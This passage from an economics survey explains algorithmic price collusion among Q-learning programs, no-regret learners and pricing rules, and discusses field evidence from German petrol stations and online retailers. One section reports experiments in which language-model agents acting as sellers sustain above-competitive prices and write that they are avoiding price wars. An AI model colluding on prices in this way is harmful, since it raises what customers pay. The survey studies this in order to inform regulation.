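If threats alone had held prices up, penalizing retaliation should have been enough to lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja anticipated that it might not be, because two programs that ignore each other can both settle on the monopoly price. The made-up experiences remove that possibility by teaching each seller that undercutting is profitable. This suggests that at least some of the high prices can survive without retaliation. The evidence is imperfect, however, because the penalty relies on a rough label that counts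 any price below the recent median as a defection. Sivachandran and Paleja also assume that Q-learners punish. Their measure can't establish this, because a program may react to a rival's price without deterring undercutting.

### Using noise and patience to tell the causes apart

Collusion sustained by threats should respond differently to market changes than collusion caused by learning errors. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) used this idea in a simulated financial market. A few traders know what an asset is worth, while others, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. When the informed traders place large orders, they push the price towards the asset's true value and reduce profits for all informed traders, so they collude by placing smaller orders.

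The informed traders are Q-learning programs that remember the last period's price and asset value. When there is little noise, an unusual price is good evidence that somebody traded too much. The programs then learn a strategy close to Green and Porter's, trading aggressively for a while after the price strays too far. They learn it only if there are also many investors who ignore news about the asset. Without those investors, prices respond so strongly to informed trading that the traders must hold back anyway, and the price is too weak a signal of what each trader did.

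Dou and colleagues prove that when there is a lot of noise, price triggers can't support collusion even among fully rational traders. The programs still earned more than the competitive profit, because bad luck affects them for longer than good luck. Suppose a small order always earns 3, while a large one earns 10 or loses 2 with equal probability, for an average of 4. A program that correctly values the large order at 4, but gives half the weight to the latest result, lowers its estimate to 1 after one loss and switches to small orders. After a win, it raises its estimate to 7 and places another large order. If that order loses, the estimate drops to 2.5 and the program switches to small orders. An estimate that is too high gets corrected because the program keeps placing large orders, but one that is too low remains until the program tries a large order again as a random experiment. This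 makes all the programs trade more cautiously, which raises their profits.

| Change in the market | Collusion through price triggers | Collusion through biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Weakens | Strengthens |
| Lower δ | Weakens | Hardly changes |

By these criteria, Calvano and colleagues' programs look more like users of threats, since their profits fell both when δ was lower and when noise hid what the rival had done. The noise test may not work in other markets, because noise also lowered the prices of Hansen and colleagues' sellers, who had no threats to use, by making their experiments less correlated. Varying patience is the better test, although changing δ also changes how a Q-learner updates its values.

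Better algorithms could remove the learning bias, but the traders might not adopt them. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning would be, the programs settled on less advanced versions, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models don't have to discover punishment by trial and error, because their training data covers cartels and price wars. Fish and colleagues showed that such models can reach high prices when they act as sellers, even when the instructions are reworded. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how the outcome depends on patience and information. They used the same demand as Calvano and colleagues and a small open model from DeepSeek. Each period, the model received its cost, its discount factor, its previous plan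 and up to 100 periods of market history, but no description of demand. It then set a price and explained its choice.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both with δ = 0.95 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One with δ = 0.95, one with δ = 0 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both with δ = 0 | 1.47 | About 0% |
| Both with δ = 0.95, but only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |

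Prices rose with patience and fell when one seller could no longer watch the other, as deterrence predicts. But pairing a patient seller with one that had δ = 0 removed only about half of the price increase. With grim trigger, it should have ended the collusion completely, because both sellers must be patient enough to sustain it.

Patient models also failed to coordinate with Q-learners, and prices stayed within 8 percent of the competitive level. When all the sellers were patient models, three sellers charged an average of 2.00, even more than two sellers did. Four charged 1.63, and five never settled. A difference in size between two patient models barely mattered, though the larger one tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow.

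The patient models often mention avoiding a price war in their written reasoning, but Keppo and colleagues warn that such text is not a reliable account of how a model reaches its decision. The instructions also state the discount factor outright, so the effect of δ may arise because a model given a value of 0 simply recalls that sellers in that position compete. Each condition had only ten runs, though the main findings also held for a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Both models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, which may be better at coordinating or at finding a profitable way to cheat.

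### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who studied petrol stations in Germany as pricing algorithms spread. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted algorithms, but did not change significantly when a station was the only one to adopt. Software that only predicted demand better or cut costs should also have helped stations that adopted it alone, so the pattern suggests that the algorithms affected how stations competed.

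The margins rose gradually over about two years, which looks like learning, but the simulated learners are far slower. The stations changed their prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, a million periods of Q-learning would take 114 years, and the 50,000 periods in Frick's simulations would take almost six. Either the stations' software learned in some other way, or it had a head start. Frick also points out that human petrol retailers in an earlier study, by Byrne and de Roos, took about as long to begin colluding, so the timing doesn't show that algorithms were responsible. Sivachandran and Paleja cite similar findings from online pharmacies and other online markets.

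None of this shows whether the stations' algorithms punish price cuts. Price records seldom include the kind of price cut that would reveal it, and firms rarely disclose how their software works. Calvano and colleagues propose that competition authorities obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they couldn't do with a human manager. The authorities would also need the rivals' algorithms, because an algorithm may respond quite differently to rivals it has not trained with.

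## A myopic learner facing a patient rival

When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model with a myopic one (δ = 0), prices stayed above the competitive level. Grim trigger can't explain this, but a patient firm can influence a myopic rival without threats, by changing which price or output earns the rival most today.

### Leading a rival that ignores the future

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players care about the long run and others only about the current period. A short-run player always makes its best reply to what it expects the others to do now. This rules out many outcomes, but a version of the folk theorem holds for those that remain. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the short-run player always defects, so the long-run player does too.

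In the output duopoly, suppose firm 1 is patient and firm 2 has δ = 0. The full cartel is impossible, because if firm 1 made its cartel output of 75 units, firm 2 would make 112.5. But if firm 1 settles on an output q, firm 2 will make (300 − q)/2 units and the price will also be (300 − q)/2. Firm 1 then earns q(300 − q)/2, so it does best by making 150 units. Firm 2 makes 75 units and the price is 75, so customers do better than under competition, where the price is 100. Firm 1 earns 11,250, the same as in the cartel, and firm 2 earns 5,625. This is the Stackelberg outcome from the section on the folk theorem.

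Leading a rival also takes patience. If firm 2 responds to firm 1's output from the previous month, firm 1 loses 2,500 in its first month at 150 units, because firm 2 is still making 100. It then gains 1,250 a month. The expansion is profitable only if δ is at least 2/3, which is higher than the 0.529 needed to sustain the full cartel with grim trigger. A smaller expansion is profitable at a lower δ.

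By the theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues, a patient firm 1 could earn almost any average profit between 5,625 and 11,250. Some of the equilibria have high prices. For example, firm 1 might make 50 units and firm 2 might make 125, at a price of 125. But firm 1 would then earn only 6,250, and a patient firm has little apparent reason to accept that when it could earn 10,000 by competing.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) showed that a little doubt about how the patient player will behave removes the equilibria that are bad for that player. Suppose, for simplicity, that firm 1 can make either 100 or 150 units a month and firm 2 either 75 or 100. Firm 2 thinks there is a 1 percent chance that firm 1 is stubborn and will make 150 every month whatever happens. Firm 2 earns more from making 75 whenever it thinks firm 1 is more likely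 to make 150 than 100.

If firm 2 thinks there is at most a one-half chance that firm 1 will make 150 units in a month, and firm 1 does, firm 2's estimate of the probability that firm 1 is stubborn at least doubles. An estimate that starts at 1 percent can double at most six times without passing 100 percent. So if firm 1 always makes 150 units, firm 2 makes 100 in at most six months and 75 in all the others. Firm 1 can always choose to behave like the stubborn type, so at δ = 0.99 it averages at least 11,030 in any equilibrium. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, proves the general result by the same counting argument.

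Firm 2 is myopic only in that it gives the future no weight. It remembers every month and updates its beliefs correctly. Much simpler rivals can be exploited in the same way. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), people played a quantity duopoly against computers that followed one of five learning rules, without knowing which. Players often tried to steer the computer, and every rule except imitation could be exploited. In the duopoly, an imitator would copy the leader's 150 units and drive the price to zero, which may explain why imitation resists exploitation.

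### When leadership raises prices

Leadership has the opposite effect on customers when firms set prices for competing but different products. Suppose a seller that charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units, and neither firm has any costs. A rival with δ = 0 responds to a price of p by charging (12 + p)/4, so a patient leader earns p(15 − 1.75p) and maximizes its profit by charging about 4.29.

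| Outcome | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static Nash outcome | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Patient firm leads | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

In both markets the leader wants its rival to compete less hard. When firms choose quantities, the rival cuts its output if it expects more from the leader, so the leader expands and the price falls. When firms choose prices, the rival raises its price if it expects a higher one from the leader, so the leader raises its price and both firms gain. The gains are small, though, and the rival gets most of them.

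### A random price against a learner

If the two products are identical, a leader that sets a fixed price loses every customer to a rival charging one cent less, so the leader has to make its price unpredictable. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study such a market, in which one seller adopts a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then picks the pricing policy that earns it the most in total.

Suppose that in the earlier market, where a customer will pay up to $10, prices are set in cents and the second seller draws its price at random between zero and $10 each month, ignoring everything the learner does. At a price of p dollars the learner sells with probability 1 − p/10, so its best price is $5. Its no-regret guarantee means it will charge about $5 almost all the time. On average, the learner earns $2.50 a month, the second seller earns $1.25, and customers pay $3.75, compared with a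 cent or two in the static Nash outcome.

The second seller can do better by choosing how often it charges each price. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability c/p, for every p between c and $10. The learner then earns c a month on average at any price in this range, so a tiny change in the probabilities can make a price just under $10 its best choice. Once the learner settles there, the second seller undercuts it in most months and charges $10 in the rest, when it sells nothing. The second seller's average profit is c ln(10/c), which is highest when c is 10/e, or about $3.68. Both sellers then earn an average of $3.68 a month, and customers pay $7.36 on average.

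Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figure numerically, 2/e or about 74 percent of the monopoly price, for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their proofs guarantee much less. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, it earns at least 6/625 of the monopoly price per period, which is under 10 cents here. If it earns a fraction c of the monopoly price, the learner earns at least c²/8 of that price. These minimums matter because they don't shrink as the possible prices get closer together, while the competitive price goes to zero.

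The high price can also be an equilibrium between algorithms. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in 2019 that an opponent can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against a learner with no swap regret, though it can against a mean-based one. The second seller already earns that payoff with a fixed random price, so it can't gain noticeably from any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. The learner can't gain either, since it is already making its best reply to fixed odds. Prices can therefore stay high without threats, even when both sellers are maximizing profit.

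Since two mean-based learners compete the price down, replacing one of them with a seller that plans ahead raises it. (The proof of their convergence in the full version by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues allows them an absurdly long time, a multiple of 20⁶⁰ rounds with just 20 prices, though real learners may be much faster.)

### Markets with more sellers

A learner makes high prices harder to sustain when the market has more sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) starts with N sellers that hold the price at the monopoly level, normalized to 1. One seller then switches to no-regret learning, as might happen when a person takes over from a pricing program.

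If the learner's average profit is c, no fixed price would have earned it more than c, so its rivals' lowest price was above p in at most a fraction c/p of periods. This limits the average price to c(1 + ln(1/c)). In the original equilibrium no seller could gain by switching strategies, so with equal shares the learner earns at most about 1/N. The average price is then at most (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.33 with ten.

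Several learners lower the price further. With M learners, the long-run price can't exceed M/e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two learners, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The result that a single learner can break up a cartel assumes that the other sellers keep strategies designed for a market without a learner. If they know about the learner and adapt to it, the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are, because they no longer have to keep the learner's profit low.

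### Pricing rules as commitments

A firm can also commit itself by letting a program set its prices. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

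The price-setting example has the same pattern. A slow retailer is in the leader's position because it has to keep its price while faster rivals respond. In the table, the follower charges less and earns more than the leader. The retailers may also differ in ways unrelated to speed, such as delivery or customer loyalty. Using a model fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent.

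This kind of price increase can happen even if both sellers have no patience (δ = 0). The fast seller makes its best reply to the price it sees, and the slow one maximizes its profit until its next price change, knowing how the fast one will react. The earlier proof that firms with δ = 0 always play the static Nash outcome still holds, but the stage game has changed because one seller now moves first.

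A fast seller can raise prices much further with a rule that isn't its best reply. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. In the price-setting market above, suppose a program always charges 0.50 less than the rival. A rival that charges p then sells 11.5 − p units, so it does best at 5.75, and the program charges 5.25. The rival earns 33.1 and the seller with the program earns 38.1, more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit. The rule removes most of the rival's reason to cut its price, because a cut no longer wins customers from the other seller.

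The program can influence a rival with δ = 0 this way only if it responds before the current period's customers have bought. Fudenberg and colleagues make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation becomes possible again if the short-run player moves first and the long-run player can punish defection within the same period.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, calculate how far a fast seller could influence a myopic rival's pricing. In their example, both sellers charge 1.00 in the static Nash outcome and 2.00 in a cartel. The fast seller uses a program that responds instantly. It charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise drops to its best reply to the rival's price. No other price would give the rival a higher current profit, so the rival charges 2.15. The fast seller earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under competition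 and 1.00 in the cartel.

The rival doesn't have to know about the program. Brown and MacKay simulate a rival that sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raised its profit. The program charges less when the rival does, so the rival sees low prices as unprofitable. In one run, the rival settled above the static price after about 20 periods, far sooner than the Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues studied.

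### Where patience is still needed

Commitment makes patience more effective, but the large price increases in these examples all still depend on at least one seller that values the future. The program that charges 1.93 could earn more today by charging about 1.38, given the rival's 2.15. In Brown and MacKay's model, its restraint depends on the product of δ and the probability that the owner can't change the program next period. If either is zero, the owner gains nothing from commitment, and a fast program raises prices only to 1.05 and 1.14.

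The same is true of the random price. While the learner charges just under $10, the second seller could earn almost $10 every month by charging a cent less, instead of an average of $3.68. A seller with δ = 0 would do that. A patient seller doesn't, because the learner would soon lower its own price. Neither algorithm contains an explicit threat, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues say, but the learner's ordinary price adjustment deters undercutting much as a threat would.

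A no-regret learner responds to how often each price has occurred, whether or not the odds behind those prices are credible, so it can end up at a high price that a more sophisticated myopic rival would never reach. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a patient player often loses from having to randomize when a short-run rival sees only its actual choices. A rational rival would expect the second seller to skip the months at $10, when it sells nothing. For the seller to be willing to charge $10, its later profits would have to be lower after it draws a profitable price, and in this market that would wipe out its gain. This agrees with Obara and Zincenko's result that one seller with δ = 0 keeps the price at cost in a two-seller market of this kind.

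Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) reply in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that their test for swap regret would still detect this arrangement. The second seller would fail the test because it keeps passing up large profits it could earn at slightly different prices, while the learner would pass even though it charges nearly $10 almost every month.
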